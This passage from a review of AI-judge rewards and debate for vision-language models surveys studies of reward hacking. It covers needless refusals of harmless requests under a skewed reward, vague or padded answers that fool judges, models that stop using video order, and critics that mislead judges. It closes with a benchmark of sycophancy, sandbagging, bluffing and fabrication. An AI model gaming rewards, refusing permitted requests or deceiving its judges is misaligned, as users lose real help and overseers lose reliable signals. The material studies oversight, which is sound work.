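Sun and colleagues responded by giving the reward model written facts about the image. For a COCO photograph, it received the five human captions, and for questions from a dataset with written explanations, it received three of the explanations. If a student's answer mentioned a kettle, the reward model could compare it with the text as well as the picture. Sun and colleagues also penalized length, as well as wrong answers to questions with a known answer.

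The table shows the effect on a student with 7 billion parameters. MMBench is a multiple-choice test of general ability, and POPE consists of questions about whether objects are present. GPT-4 grades the other two tests.

| Training | MMBench | POPE | LLaVA's test set | MMHal-Bench, hallucination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | 52.1 | 82.7 | 86.3 | 1.8 |
| Plus a 7B reward model | 50.8 | 82.7 | 87.8 | 1.8 |
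| Plus a 13B reward model | 48.9 | 82.7 | 93.4 | 1.8 |
| Plus a 13B reward model with facts and penalties | 51.4 | 81.5 | 94.1 | 2.1 |

Without the remedy, the 13B reward model raised the student's score on open-ended questions by 7 points and left its hallucination score unchanged. Sun and colleagues attribute this result to longer answers. One would also expect it from a reward model with informativeness bias. The 13B model produced a much larger gain on open-ended questions than the 7B one, but no fewer hallucinations.

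The remedy helped, but the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the captions from that of the penalties. MMHal-Bench has only 96 questions, and Sun and colleagues warn that short or evasive answers can score well on it, so the length penalty alone might explain part of the gain. One of their examples of a more helpful answer also goes beyond the evidence. When asked where a photograph was taken, the supervised model said the Houston airport, while LLaVA-RLHF named the baggage claim area of George Bush Intercontinental Airport. Houston has two large airports, and the reference answer mentions only a sign welcoming people to the city.

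### Judges in developers' own training

Few images come with five human captions. Developers of later models usually give the judge a reference answer to the question instead. In *VisionThink* (2025), a text-only judge compares the student's answer with the reference and never receives the image. The developers restricted the reward to 0 or 1 to limit the effect of the judge's mistakes. Using a judge let them train on 130,000 general questions whose valid answers vary too much for exact matching.

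The Qwen team uses rules or runs code to score answers on tasks such as mathematics and visual puzzles. For open-ended questions about images, according to the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report*, Qwen2.5-VL-72B or the text-only Qwen3 compares the student model's answers with a reference and scores them on several qualities. The team thinks rules protect better against reward hacking, but that judges are less likely to reject valid answers with unusual wording.

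A reference answer can be used to check only what it covers, so false statements on the way to a correct answer can go unpenalized. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, lists this among the typical patterns in vision-language models, which may reason plausibly from things the image doesn't contain or reach correct answers through steps that contradict each other. One remedy it lists, Vision-SR1's reward for descriptions, did little about this problem.

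*GLM-4.5V and GLM-4.1V-Thinking* (2025), a report on two models from the Chinese developer Z.ai, gives the most detailed account of failures. Rules score tasks such as locating objects and transcribing text. A model judge checks whether answers about long documents match the reference, and does the same for charts, videos and general questions when exact matching fails. In pilot runs of more than 500 iterations, the model being trained began to answer a counting question with "a correct number between 0 and 10" and a physics question with "a velocity very close to the speed of light". Some judges gave both answers a high reward, presumably because neither contradicts the reference.

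Another of the developers' runs covered many skills, with a carefully tuned verifier for science and mathematics but weak ones for other questions about single and multiple images. The reward on single-image questions rose without any gain in accuracy, and on multi-image questions the student learned shortcuts that repeatedly fooled the verifier. After step 150, the reward for science and mathematics stopped rising too, and scores on MMMU, MathVista and a test of science diagrams dropped sharply. The developers conclude that one weak verifier can ruin training in every domain. Their evidence is mainly the timing, and a second run with only the weak verifiers repaired would be more convincing.

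They now require the student to mark its final answer, and they compare only that part with the reference. They also recommend testing each verifier on the kind of answers it will receive, and they rewrite multiple-choice questions so that the student can't earn reward by guessing. However, they drop the penalty for drifting from the starting model, so the verifiers are the main protection against answers like those above.

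The Qwen team describes a different failure that arose when they trained a student model to inspect images with tools. Qwen3-32B judged the student's final answer, and Qwen2.5-VL-72B judged whether the student had interpreted the tools' output properly and reasoned coherently. In early experiments, the student ended up making only one tool call however difficult the task, because one call was enough to satisfy both judges. The team added a reward for matching a target number of calls, which Qwen2.5-VL-72B had set for each task in advance. This removes the incentive to stop after one call, but a student could in principle reach the target with useless calls.

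*GLM-5V-Turbo* (2026) describes still broader training, on over 30 categories of task at once, with rules and model judges combined into one reward. Compared with supervised training, this improved object location by 4.8% on RefCOCO and text reading by 4.2% on OCRBench. Both benchmarks have fixed answers, so a reward that relies partly on judges can produce real gains. The paper's account of the reward system mentions no exploits. Each example carries a label for its source, so the developers can track the reward for each source separately, which would make a single weak verifier easier to spot. Abilities left out of reinforcement learning sometimes declined.

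### A controlled experiment from 2B to 32B

Developers have described hacks they noticed and fixed. To measure how often hacking occurs, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, trained Qwen3-VL models of 2, 4, 8 and 32 billion parameters on rewards with known weaknesses. In the main task, the model receives an image and a request, and should answer harmless requests and refuse dangerous ones. They first gave each model supervised training on 2,439 examples, then trained it on 649 clear-cut requests with GRPO, a common group-based method, using eight answers per request. The test had 320 requests, 239 harmless and 81 risky.

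The outcome-only reward depends mainly on whether the student refused:

| Type of request | Refusing earns | Answering earns |
|---|---|---|
| Risky | +3.0 | −3.0 |
| Harmless | −1.5 | +1.5 |
| Ambiguous | +2.0 | +0.5 |

A student that always recognised risk would still make the right choice on clear-cut requests, but an uncertain one does better by refusing too often. If it puts the chance of danger at $p$, refusing has an expected gain of $6p$ from the risky case and an expected loss of $3(1-p)$ from the harmless one, so refusing is the better choice whenever $p$ is above one third.

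This reward also ignores what an answer contains. The answer-aware reward adds a comparison with a reference written by a larger model, Qwen3.5-397B:

$$r = 0.5\,b + 3\sqrt{c} + g$$

Here $b$ is a rescaled score for refusing or answering, $c$ is the share of the reference's words that appear in the student's answer, and $g$ combines small adjustments for length and repetition used in both rewards. The table applies the formulas to three answers to "What is on the counter?", with the correct answer as the reference.

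| Answer | Outcome-only | Answer-aware |
|---|---|---|
| Two mugs and a toaster are on the counter. | 1.51 | 3.51 |
| Two mugs, a toaster and a kettle are on the counter. | 1.49 | 3.49 |
| There are some things on it. | 1.54 | 1.95 |

The outcome-only reward is highest for the empty answer because that answer is the shortest. The answer-aware reward corrects this, but inventing a kettle reduces the reward by only 0.02, the deduction for two extra words.

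After training, Qwen3-VL-235B acted as the final arbiter. It received the image, the request, its risk label, a reference answer and the student's answer, and decided whether the answer was a case of hacking, such as a needless refusal or a generic reply. The reward hacking rate is the share of all answers that it marked this way:

$$\text{RHR} = \Pr[\text{arbiter marks } y_{\text{RL}} \text{ as hacking}]$$

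The newly rewarded failure rate counts only the requests on which the training reward scores the new answer $y_{\text{RL}}$ above the answer $y_{\text{SFT}}$ that the model gave before reinforcement learning:

$$\text{NRFR} = \Pr[\text{arbiter marks } y_{\text{RL}} \text{ as hacking} \mid r(y_{\text{RL}}) > r(y_{\text{SFT}})]$$

For example, if 40 of 100 answers are hacking, including 25 of the 50 whose reward rose, the overall rate is 40% and the newly rewarded failure rate is 50%. Yao and colleagues found that the newly rewarded failure rate was higher than the overall rate for the 2B and 32B models under both rewards. This shows that gains in reward were concentrated on bad answers. They conclude that reinforcement learning creates failures, but the measure alone doesn't establish that, because it doesn't check whether the model's earlier answer was already a failure.

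The arbiter also scored each model's answers from 0 to 10 before and after reinforcement learning, and these scores are better evidence that training did harm. Under the outcome-only reward, the average fell by 0.98 points for the 2B model and 0.64 for the 32B model, and 54.9% of the 32B model's answers scored lower. The table gives the hacking rates, and its last column shows how many answers got worse under the answer-aware reward.

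| Model | Hacking, outcome-only | Hacking, answer-aware | Answers that got worse, answer-aware |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2B | 42.6% | 25.5% | 40.0% |
| 4B | 33.2% | 16.6% | 35.3% |
| 8B | 19.1% | 14.5% | 41.7% |
| 32B | 18.3% | 11.9% | 26.4% |

Larger models hacked less, but under the outcome-only reward the improvement nearly stopped between 8B and 32B, and a larger model alone did not turn the average loss in score into a gain. With the answer-aware reward, the average score rose slightly at every size, by 0.01 to 0.48 points.

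The figures for answers that got worse need some caution because they count any drop in score, however small, and Yao and colleagues don't report how often two equally good answers get different scores by chance. The arbiter also received the two answers in a fixed order, with labels showing which came from the model trained with reinforcement learning, which could bias its scores in either direction.

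Adding ambiguous requests to both training and testing raised the 2B model's hacking rate from 42.6% to 48.1% under the outcome-only reward. Yao and colleagues attribute the increase to the reward rather than the difficulty of the requests. But the skewed reward for refusing can't be the whole explanation, because the rate rose almost as much under the answer-aware reward, from 25.5% to 30.6%, even though that reward favours answering ambiguous requests.

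In a separate stress test, the reward was +5 for one exact refusal sentence and −1 for most other replies, whatever the request. GRPO produced hacking rates of 48–53% in the three smaller models, while RLOO, another training algorithm, produced 67–68%. With a third algorithm, DAPO, the rate fell from 67.2% in the 2B model to 45.5% in the 8B model. Yao and colleagues recommend GRPO when the reward may be unreliable. But always refusing earned the highest reward in this test, so GRPO's lower rates may only mean that it learned more slowly, and a longer run could narrow the difference.

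### Whether a model judge closes the gap

Neither reward above involves the image, so Yao and colleagues added a check for visual evidence. For the safety requests they used keywords. Qwen3.5-397B listed about 19 things visible in each training image, and the student earned points for using words from the list and lost points for words found in neither the list nor the reference. For questions about charts, Qwen3-VL-235B instead looked at the image during training and judged whether the answer fitted it. The results for the 2B model were:

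| Task | Check added to the answer-aware reward | Hacking without the check | Hacking with the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety requests | Keywords | 25.5% | 27.7% |
| Charts | Model judge | 10.0% | 8.5% |

Yao and colleagues compared a model judge on charts with keyword checks on safety requests, so both the task and the way of checking differed. They say they changed only the way of checking, and conclude that a reliable model judge reduces hacking while keywords increase it. They don't report results for the other two combinations, which they would need to separate the effect of the check from that of the task.

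The differences are also small, since 2.2 percentage points on 320 requests is about seven answers. But the keyword check raised the rate at all four sizes, by 2.2 to 3.4 points, and on the ambiguous test it raised the 2B model's rate from 30.6% to 36.7%, or about 31 more answers out of 512. This is reasonable evidence that the keyword check didn't help and some evidence that it did harm. Harm would also be consistent with the reward, since a student can earn points by naming objects without using them to answer the question.

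The evidence for the model judge is weaker. Yao and colleagues don't say how many chart questions the test contained, so we can't tell how many answers the 1.5-point drop represents. More importantly, the same judge supplied the reward and graded the final results, so the student may only have learned what that judge accepts.

Even on the safety requests, where the arbiter took no part in training, a Qwen3-VL model graded Qwen3-VL students. Yao and colleagues provide no human labels and acknowledge that the rates may reflect the arbiter's biases. Any preference the arbiter has for its own model family would largely cancel out when comparing answers from before and after training, but mistakes it shares with the students would not. If larger students make mistakes more like the arbiter's, part of the apparent benefit of size could come from errors the arbiter missed.

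This matters less for needless refusals, which the arbiter can identify from the text, the risk label and the reference. The finding that a crude reward teaches models to refuse too much or reply vaguely is therefore fairly secure. The claim that a model judge keeps answers faithful to the image still needs to be tested with an evaluator from another model family, or with human evaluators.

### Video models and the order of events

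A student can also neglect the visual input when the reward comes from a rule and the answer key is correct. Xu (2026), in *When Does a Video-Language Model Stop Watching?*, trained Qwen3-VL-8B on questions about videos, with 90% of the reward for a correct answer and 10% for the right format. Xu tested whether the model used the video by shuffling the frames of test videos and counting how often the model's answers to five-way multiple-choice questions stayed the same.

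Early in training, 75–78% of answers stayed the same when the video's frames were shuffled. Between about steps 16 and 24 the share rose abruptly, then levelled off at about 91%. A second run with a different random seed followed nearly the same curve. Xu interprets the rise as the point where the model stops watching the video, but the measure only detects whether the model ignores the order of events. Shuffling leaves every frame intact, so a model could use the content of every frame and still give the same answer to a question such as what colour a car is.

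Xu then subtracted a penalty of strength $\lambda$ whenever an answer was correct and stayed the same after shuffling:

$$r = r_{\text{base}} - \lambda h$$

Here $r_{\text{base}}$ is the original reward, and $h$ is 1 for such an answer and 0 otherwise. The table shows the levels that training settled at. The last column is the difference between the previous two.

| $\lambda$ | Answer unchanged by shuffling | Correct | Correct and unchanged | Correct and changed |
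|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 91% | 82% | 78% | 4% |
| 1 | 67% | 61% | 47% | 14% |
| 2 | 48% | 55% | 38% | 17% |

With $\lambda = 1$, the share of unchanged answers rose to about 89%, almost as high as without a penalty, before falling. With $\lambda = 2$, the share fell earlier but fluctuated more. The strength of the penalty thus controlled both how common unchanged answers became and whether they later became less common.

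Accuracy fell from 82% to 55%. Xu argues that much of the lost accuracy had come from the shortcut. The design of the reward may also have contributed. At $\lambda = 1$, a correct answer that doesn't depend on the order of frames earns 0, while a wrong answer in the right format earns 0.1, so the student earns more by answering a question about the colour of a car wrongly. Between $\lambda = 0$ and $\lambda = 2$, correct answers that depended on the order rose by 13 percentage points, but correct answers that didn't depend on it fell by 40. Applying the penalty only to questions about the order of events would avoid punishing sound answers to other questions.

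To test timing, Xu also took three checkpoints from the run without a penalty and trained each for 50 more steps with $\lambda = 1$. The share of unchanged answers fell to 60% when the penalty started before the abrupt rise and to 74–78% when it started during the rise, and ended between 78% and 88% when it started afterwards. Xu concludes that developers should apply such a penalty early. But the full 150-step run at $\lambda = 1$ also reversed the habit only after it had formed, so a late penalty may just need more than 50 steps to work.

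## Debate before a judge who sees less

A student can exploit an automated judge's mistakes during training because no one points them out to the judge. Debate adds a second model with an incentive to point them out. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate in *AI safety via debate* (2018) as a way for people to supervise models more capable than themselves.

### The argument for debate

Both debaters receive a question and state their answers. They then take turns making short statements, and the judge picks the debater who gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum. The debaters can be copies of one model, and they may give the same answer, so neither has to defend a falsehood. After training, the model can answer questions without a debate.

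The proposal rests on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. Irving and colleagues illustrate this with a cat photograph that the judge can't see. Each debater may reveal one pixel. The honest debater says that a small rectangle contains the cat's green eye. The liar says the animal is a dog and the green is a blade of grass. The honest debater replies that grass would continue above or below the rectangle. The liar must now invent a story that fits everything said so far, and the honest debater can refute it by finding one place where it fails. Irving and colleagues played this game informally and found it extremely difficult to lie, but they ran no formal test.

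A short debate can settle a question too large for the judge because the debaters pursue only the part they dispute. Irving and colleagues show this with counting prime numbers, and the same method would work for counting cars in an aerial photograph. Suppose the photograph is divided into 1,024 squares and debater A claims it shows 3,000 cars. A must also give a count for each half, and the two must add up to 3,000. If the total is false, at least one of these counts is false, and debater B says which. A then splits that half in the same way, and the process repeats. After ten splits they disagree about a single square, so the judge has to check only ten additions and that square.

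In general, let $H$ be the judge's verdict on a question $q$, with 1 for "accept". The judge can work alone, hear one model's evidence $x$, or also hear an opponent's reply $y$:

$$H(q) \qquad\quad \exists x\; H(q,x) \qquad\quad \exists x\, \forall y\; H(q,x,y)$$

The middle formula means that a claim passes if some evidence makes the judge accept it. In the right-hand one, it passes only if some evidence convinces the judge whatever the opponent replies. Each further round adds another pair of moves. If the judge is a fast algorithm (one that runs in polynomial time), it can solve problems in the class P by itself, in the larger class NP with one adviser, and in the still larger class PSPACE with a long enough debate. PSPACE includes perfect play in many board games. Irving and colleagues stress that this is an analogy, since it assumes perfect debaters.

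Their argument needs several conditions to hold:

- The judge can correctly settle the last, smallest disagreement. People tend to judge arguments by what they already believe, and a debater could take advantage of that.
- The evidence that debaters reveal is genuine. If a debater could fake the pixel, the game would be useless.
- The debaters are about equally strong, because a much stronger liar might tell lies that the other can't refute.
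- Training reaches honest play and stays there. Two honest debaters might forget how to expose lies, after which one of them could start lying and win.
- The honest debater can afford to make its case.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras address the last condition in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023). In the original framework, the honest side may have to simulate an AI system for an exponential number of steps. They design debates in which the honest side can always succeed with a polynomial number of steps, even if the dishonest side uses exponentially many.

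### Four or six pixels of a handwritten digit

Irving and colleagues tested the idea on MNIST, a collection of images of handwritten digits. They trained a small network to recognise a digit from a few bright pixels picked at random, then used it as the judge. Two search programs saw the whole image, and one argued for the true digit while the other argued for a false one. They announced their digits, then took turns revealing single pixels to the judge, trying 10,000 continuations per move. The program whose digit the judge scored higher won. The program arguing for a false digit tried all nine on each image and won if any of them beat the true digit.

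| Pixels shown | Judge's accuracy, random pixels | Honest player wins, liar may change its digit | Honest player wins, both digits announced |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

Announcing the digits mattered a lot, because a liar who can switch digits can wait to see which false one the pixels resemble. The successful lies were mostly about 8s and 9s, such as passing off a 5 as an 8. Irving and colleagues suspect this happened because players could reveal only bright pixels, so an honest player couldn't show the judge a dark spot where an 8 would have a stroke.

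The experiment shows that honesty would usually win this game, but not that players would learn to be honest through training, because Irving and colleagues fixed in advance who was honest. Random pixels are also a weak comparison, since one well-informed player choosing pixels alone might help the judge as much as a debate does.

Consultancy is a baseline for debate in which a single model tries to convince the judge. According to the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, researchers introduced it in an experiment with people, hiring half of New York University's debate team. The judges hadn't read the story and would have been right 50% of the time by guessing. They did significantly better with debate than with consultancy, and their confidence matched their accuracy more closely. In such experiments, the consultant usually has to defend the wrong answer half of the time, which makes consultancy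 easy to beat. In open consultancy, the consultant chooses which answer to defend. This is closer to ordinary AI feedback, where a student presents its own answer and nobody argues against it.

### The pixel experiment repeated in 2026

In August 2026, researchers published an improved version of the pixel experiment that compared debate with consultancy. They used images of digits, clothing (FashionMNIST), and animals and vehicles (CIFAR-10). They made a second version of each collection, altered so that a linear classifier could do no better than chance, for six variants in all. Each image had 36 cells, and the judge saw four.

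In consultancy, an agent names a class, such as "7" or "shirt", and reveals the four cells that make the judge most confident in it. In debate, the agent and an opponent reveal two cells each, and the opponent picks those that most reduce the judge's confidence in the agent's class. Neither the agent nor the opponent has to be honest, and the agent names whichever class will earn it the highest score. The main measure is how often that class is correct.

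The researchers also varied the players' skill by making them choose at random among their best $k$ options. With $k = 1$, they play perfectly. With $k$ at its maximum, they reveal random cells, and the agent picks the class the judge rates highest on average over all 58,905 possible sets of four cells. This baseline needs no skill at selecting evidence, but it is strong because averaging removes much of the judge's noise. On the ordinary digits, it was right 93.5% of the time, compared with 60.6% for the judge when it saw one random set.

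The table shows how often the agent named the correct class when the judge was fixed. In these debates, the players took turns revealing single cells.

| Images | No selection skill | Consultancy, perfect play | Debate, perfect play | Classifier that sees the whole image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 93.5% | 90.4% | 95.3% | 99.2% |
| Digits, altered | 94.7% | 72.0% | 93.3% | 99.7% |
| Clothing | 79.4% | 72.6% | 79.6% | 90.5% |
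| Clothing, altered | 72.5% | 50.6% | 73.6% | 97.0% |
| Animals and vehicles | 49.1% | 40.9% | 47.8% | 70.9% |
| Animals and vehicles, altered | 44.4% | 31.5% | 40.3% | 69.6% |

As the consultant's skill rose from none to perfect, its accuracy fell on every variant, by 3.1 to 22.8 percentage points. Debate's accuracy was much steadier, ending between 4.0 points below the baseline and 1.8 points above it. Even at its best skill level, debate beat the baseline by at most 2.9 points, and by less than one point on four of the six variants.

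Consultancy failed here in the same way as training against a faulty judge. Among tens of thousands of sets of cells, a few make the judge confident in the wrong class, and a skilled consultant finds them. An opponent who controls two of the four cells can prevent the consultant from assembling those sets. This protects the judge from manipulation but gives the judge little information about the image.

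The results with trained judges support this explanation. The researchers trained new judges on the evidence that the players had selected, with the true classes as labels, and let them see which class the agent had named. Consultancy then reached 94.4% on the ordinary digits, and the best form of debate reached 94.1%. On the altered clothing, consultancy reached 75.5% and debate 76.2%. The judges had learned mostly to believe the agent, which was mostly truthful because a false claim earned a low score whenever the cells showed it was false. Hiding which player had revealed which cell barely changed the results, so the judges made little use of the exchange between the players.

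Debate's advantage nearly disappeared once the judge had learned to weigh the evidence well and lost its exploitable faults. The complexity argument suggests that the advantage should have survived, so in this game debate works mainly as protection against reward hacking. That protection could still be valuable, because real judges have exploitable faults and developers often lack the correct answers needed to train those faults away. Irving and colleagues kept their own judge fixed for that reason.

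The result may not apply to richer debates. The players showed cells but explained nothing, and they showed only four, so an opponent who chose two of them took away half of the agent's evidence. Random cells are also informative about a digit, whereas random lines from a book rarely answer a question about it.

In one version, the debaters were allowed to agree. Both had to name a digit, and the judge saw neither choice. They often named the same digit, and then neither had a reason to reveal useful cells. The judge's own accuracy on ordinary digits fell to about 58%, slightly below its accuracy with random cells.

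### Vision-language models before a text-only judge

In *Debating for Better Reasoning* (Adhikari and Lapata, 2025), the models argued in words rather than with pixels. The debaters were four open vision-language models with about 7 billion parameters each: Molmo-O, Molmo-D, LLaVA-OneVision and Qwen2.5-VL. The judge was a text-only Qwen model with 32 billion parameters that had learned to reason by training on DeepSeek-R1's outputs.

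Adhikari and Lapata first gave every pair of models the same questions from MME, MMMU and MathVista and kept the ones the two answered differently. Each model then described the image and defended its answer for two rounds. The judge received the question, both descriptions and the arguments. It listed each debater's premises, scored them for relevance, plausibility and detail, and checked whether the best ones agreed with that debater's description. In consultancy, the judge questioned one model for two rounds about the same items.

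The table gives accuracy on the disputed questions. Each row averages over that model's disagreements with the other three.

| Model | Alone | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL | 55.0% | 59.9% | 60.5% |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 45.2% | 55.3% | 58.6% |
| Molmo-D | 37.7% | 51.7% | 58.7% |
| Molmo-O | 30.7% | 46.5% | 59.3% |

Much of Molmo-O's gain of almost 29 points must come from the judge choosing the opponent's answer, which was usually better. The row for Qwen2.5-VL, the strongest model, is more informative because a developer could simply trust that model's answers. Debate beat that policy by 5.5 points and consultancy by only 0.6. When one debater was far more accurate than the other, as with Qwen2.5-VL and Molmo-O on MME, both procedures could make results worse, presumably because the judge sometimes sided with the weaker model.

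Debate's clearer advantage was that the models' win rates were roughly in line with their accuracy. In consultancy, every model except Qwen2.5-VL tended to convince the judge more often than it was right.

The judge can't see the images, but it is over four times the size of the debaters and was trained to reason, so it may know more than they do about the college subjects in MMMU. Many questions of this kind can be answered from text alone, as Lee and colleagues' results without images showed. Having the judge answer from the two descriptions, with no debate, would help separate the effect of the arguments from the effect of its own knowledge.

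The debaters also could not prove what the image contained. Suppose they disagree about whether a kettle stands on the kitchen counter. The judge can notice a contradiction if the model that reports the kettle left it out of its own description. But if the description also mentions the kettle, the judge has two consistent stories and cannot check them against the image. Adhikari and Lapata acknowledge that an eloquent model with an invented description can mislead the judge. This setup therefore does not guarantee genuine evidence, which Irving and colleagues' argument requires.

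### Fine-tuning on the judge's reasoning

Adhikari and Lapata then extracted the reasoning behind the judge's verdicts and trained two student models to produce it from the image and the question. The students were LLaVA-1.5-7B and LLaVA-OneVision, and only LLaVA-OneVision had taken part in the debates. Adhikari and Lapata tested each student on a benchmark left out of its training data. The figures are averages over the three benchmarks.

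| Student | Before | Trained on consultancy | Trained on debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 45.3% | 43.4% | 52.1% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 63.2% | 65.0% | 67.5% |

No one supplied correct answers, and about four in ten of the judge's verdicts in debate were wrong. As in LLaVA's original training, a model that had never seen the images wrote the text the students learned from. Some of the improvement may come from imitating a larger model that reasons well. But the same judge wrote the consultancy examples, and training on those made LLaVA-1.5 slightly worse, even though there were twice as many of them. The debates must therefore have made the examples better, most likely by raising the share of correct verdicts.

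### Mistakes that both debaters make

The judge hears a question only if the debaters disagree. If both models report a kettle that isn't there, no debate takes place and the error stands. For yes-or-no questions, suppose both models are wrong on a share $s$ of the items and disagree on a share $d$, and the judge is right in a share $a$ of the debates. The final error rate is

$$s + (1-a)\,d.$$

No judge can bring this below $s$. The table shows the result for two models that are each wrong 20% of the time.

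| Both wrong on the same items | They disagree on | Judge right in 60% of debates | Judge right in 80% | Judge always right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4% (independent errors) | 32% | 16.8% | 10.4% | 4% |
| 12% | 16% | 18.4% | 15.2% | 12% |
| 20% (identical errors) | 0% | 20% | 20% | 20% |

Debate changes nothing when the models make identical errors, and improving the judge has little effect when the models share many of their errors. This limit matters in practice because vision-language models often make the same mistakes. Adhikari and Lapata also found that their more accurate models disagreed less with one another, so the judge may see fewer answers as models improve.

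On multiple-choice questions, the two models can disagree and both be wrong. Adhikari and Lapata let the judge reject both answers, but the judge then has to find the right answer without a debater to argue for it.

### Mixed results when the judge has the same information

Earlier work had included images without hiding them from the judge. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) tested debate and consultancy on nine tasks. Gemini 1.5 Pro argued, and the judges were Gemini 1.5 Pro itself and three weaker models.

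The only task with images used MMMU questions with two possible answers each, and the judge saw the image too. Debate did not differ significantly from letting the judge answer directly ($p = 0.11$). The main text reports that consultancy was significantly worse, but according to an appendix, its difference from debate wasn't clearly significant on this task. Gemini 1.5 Pro was the only judge that could read images, so the judge and debaters were the same model with the same information. The task therefore shows little about whether a weaker judge can supervise a stronger model.

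The text tasks did include weaker judges. When the questions were about an article the judge couldn't read, debate helped most judges, though giving them the article helped more. The debaters could quote passages, and a tool confirmed that the quotations were genuine. When the judge had the same information as the debaters, as in mathematics and logic, debate had little or no advantage over direct answers.

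Kenton and colleagues also let the arguing model choose which answer to defend. In open consultancy, the judge was about as likely to believe the consultant whether its answer was right or wrong. In open debate, the judge was much better at noticing wrong answers and somewhat worse at accepting right ones. Noticing wrong answers matters more for training, because rewarding a wrong answer reinforces it. The models had not been trained to debate, and Kenton and colleagues considered such training the obvious next step.

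An analysis of failures suggested that the judge was sometimes the bottleneck. In 11 of 12 failed debates about logic, the judge made a logical error. The losing debater had often identified the flaw in its opponent's argument, but the judge did not use this.

### The critic's first message

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, studied when judges do use such information. A stronger model, the proposer, solved a programming or logic problem. Another copy of that model, the critic, agreed or disagreed with the answer and gave reasons. A weaker judge could see the problem and the answer, and decided whether the answer was correct. The comparison case, open consultancy, had no critic.

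The table shows the change in macro F1 over correct and incorrect answers. The last two columns show how often the judge ran its own checks before reaching a correct verdict.

| Debater and judge | Task | Gain from debate, in points | Judge checked, consultancy | Judge checked, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Logic | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
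| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

Where debate helped, it mainly stopped judges from accepting wrong answers. Elasky and colleagues conclude that debate needs a critic that is better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and a judge that checks the critic's objections rather than summarising them. Neither condition held in the last two pairs, so it's unclear from these results which matters more. Five pairs are also too few to establish a general rule, and a simpler prompt reduced the gain for the larger Qwen pair from 14.0 to 7.3 points.

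In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal describe a success and a failure. In the success, a program had to build a tree with $n$ nodes whose subtree sizes add up to $s$. The program rejected only values of $s$ below $n$, but the minimum is $2n-1$. Without a critic, the judge retraced the examples supplied with the problem and accepted the program. The critic pointed out the correct minimum and noted that for $n = 3$, the program accepts a sum of 3 even though the minimum is 5. The judge worked through this case and rejected the program.

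In the failure case, the critic correctly objected that a program gave the wrong output for $n = 0$. The judge dismissed the objection on the mistaken grounds that the code handled this case separately.

Most of the benefit came from the critic's first message. When Elasky and colleagues removed all later rounds, the judges that had benefited from debate gave the same verdict in 94–99% of cases. Asking once for criticism takes much less computation than a full debate, and it seems to work because it gives the judge a smaller claim to check instead of a whole answer to assess. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* has a similar aim, and has models work together to find the exact point on which they disagree. Its judges were right 62.1% of the time, against 49.2% with standard debate.

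Unlike in Adhikari and Lapata's procedure, a critic examines every answer, including those it might have given itself. But a critic that shares the proposer's mistake will probably agree with it. A judge without the image also can't do the checking that made the difference here. It can recalculate a sum from a chart if it trusts the figures, but it can't confirm that the critic read them correctly.

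### Training with a critic

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, ran the training experiment that the 2024 tests did not include. They trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on text-based, competition-style mathematics problems, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a fixed judge. The same model learned to write solutions and to criticise them. The judge voted eight times on each solution. The solver's reward was the share $r$ of votes that accepted the solution, and the critic's was $1 - r$. The researchers used the correct answers only to measure the results, not to set the rewards.

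Without a critic, the solver soon learned to fool the judge. Its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell and the judge's verdicts became less reliable. Adding a critic kept the verdicts reliable for much longer and held accuracy near its peak. It raised the peak by only about two points, from 72.6% to 74.7%, while a model trained on the correct answers reached 77.3%. Stability matters more in practice than a higher peak, because developers without an answer key can't tell when accuracy has peaked. The result fits the pixel experiment with a fixed judge, where an opponent also did more to prevent exploitation than to raise the best achievable accuracy.

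The critic can exploit the judge as well. In early runs without a word limit, critiques kept getting longer until the critic won almost every time, because the judge favoured length. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this but cut short some useful explanations. Kenton and colleagues think a debater will probably learn to fool the judge unless developers restrict the players in a way like this. They also cite a similar experiment by Wells and others, in which solutions improved but critics learned to mislead the judge with spurious objections.

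Later rounds of debate may matter more in training than they did in Elasky and colleagues' tests. When Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge further, reward hacking began sooner, but letting the solver reply to the critic offset this.

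## Cross-checking among models that all see the image

A debater can help a judge who lacks the image by reporting what the image shows. When every model has the image, a second model can help in only two ways. It may make different mistakes, and so reject the kettle that the first model wrongly described. Or it may point out something the others overlooked, for example by enlarging a dark shape behind the toaster to show that it is a tea tin. Copies of one model often do neither. When Kenton and colleagues had Gemini 1.5 Pro both argue and judge with access to the image, debate made no significant difference compared with answering directly.

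### Debaters who mark the image

Pointing at the evidence is the idea behind *Debate with Images*, by Fang, Hou and colleagues, which appeared at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026. Their target is misleading answers. They count an answer as deceptive if it misrepresents how the model interpreted the image in its own reasoning, so the judge receives both the reasoning and the answer. Their benchmark, MM-DeceptionBench, has 1,013 cases covering six behaviours:

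- sycophancy, or agreeing with the user despite the image
- sandbagging, or performing below the model's real ability
- bluffing, or claiming to see more than the model can
- obfuscation, or hiding a misreading behind jargon or vague language
- deliberate omission of something important in the image
- fabrication of details that the image doesn't contain

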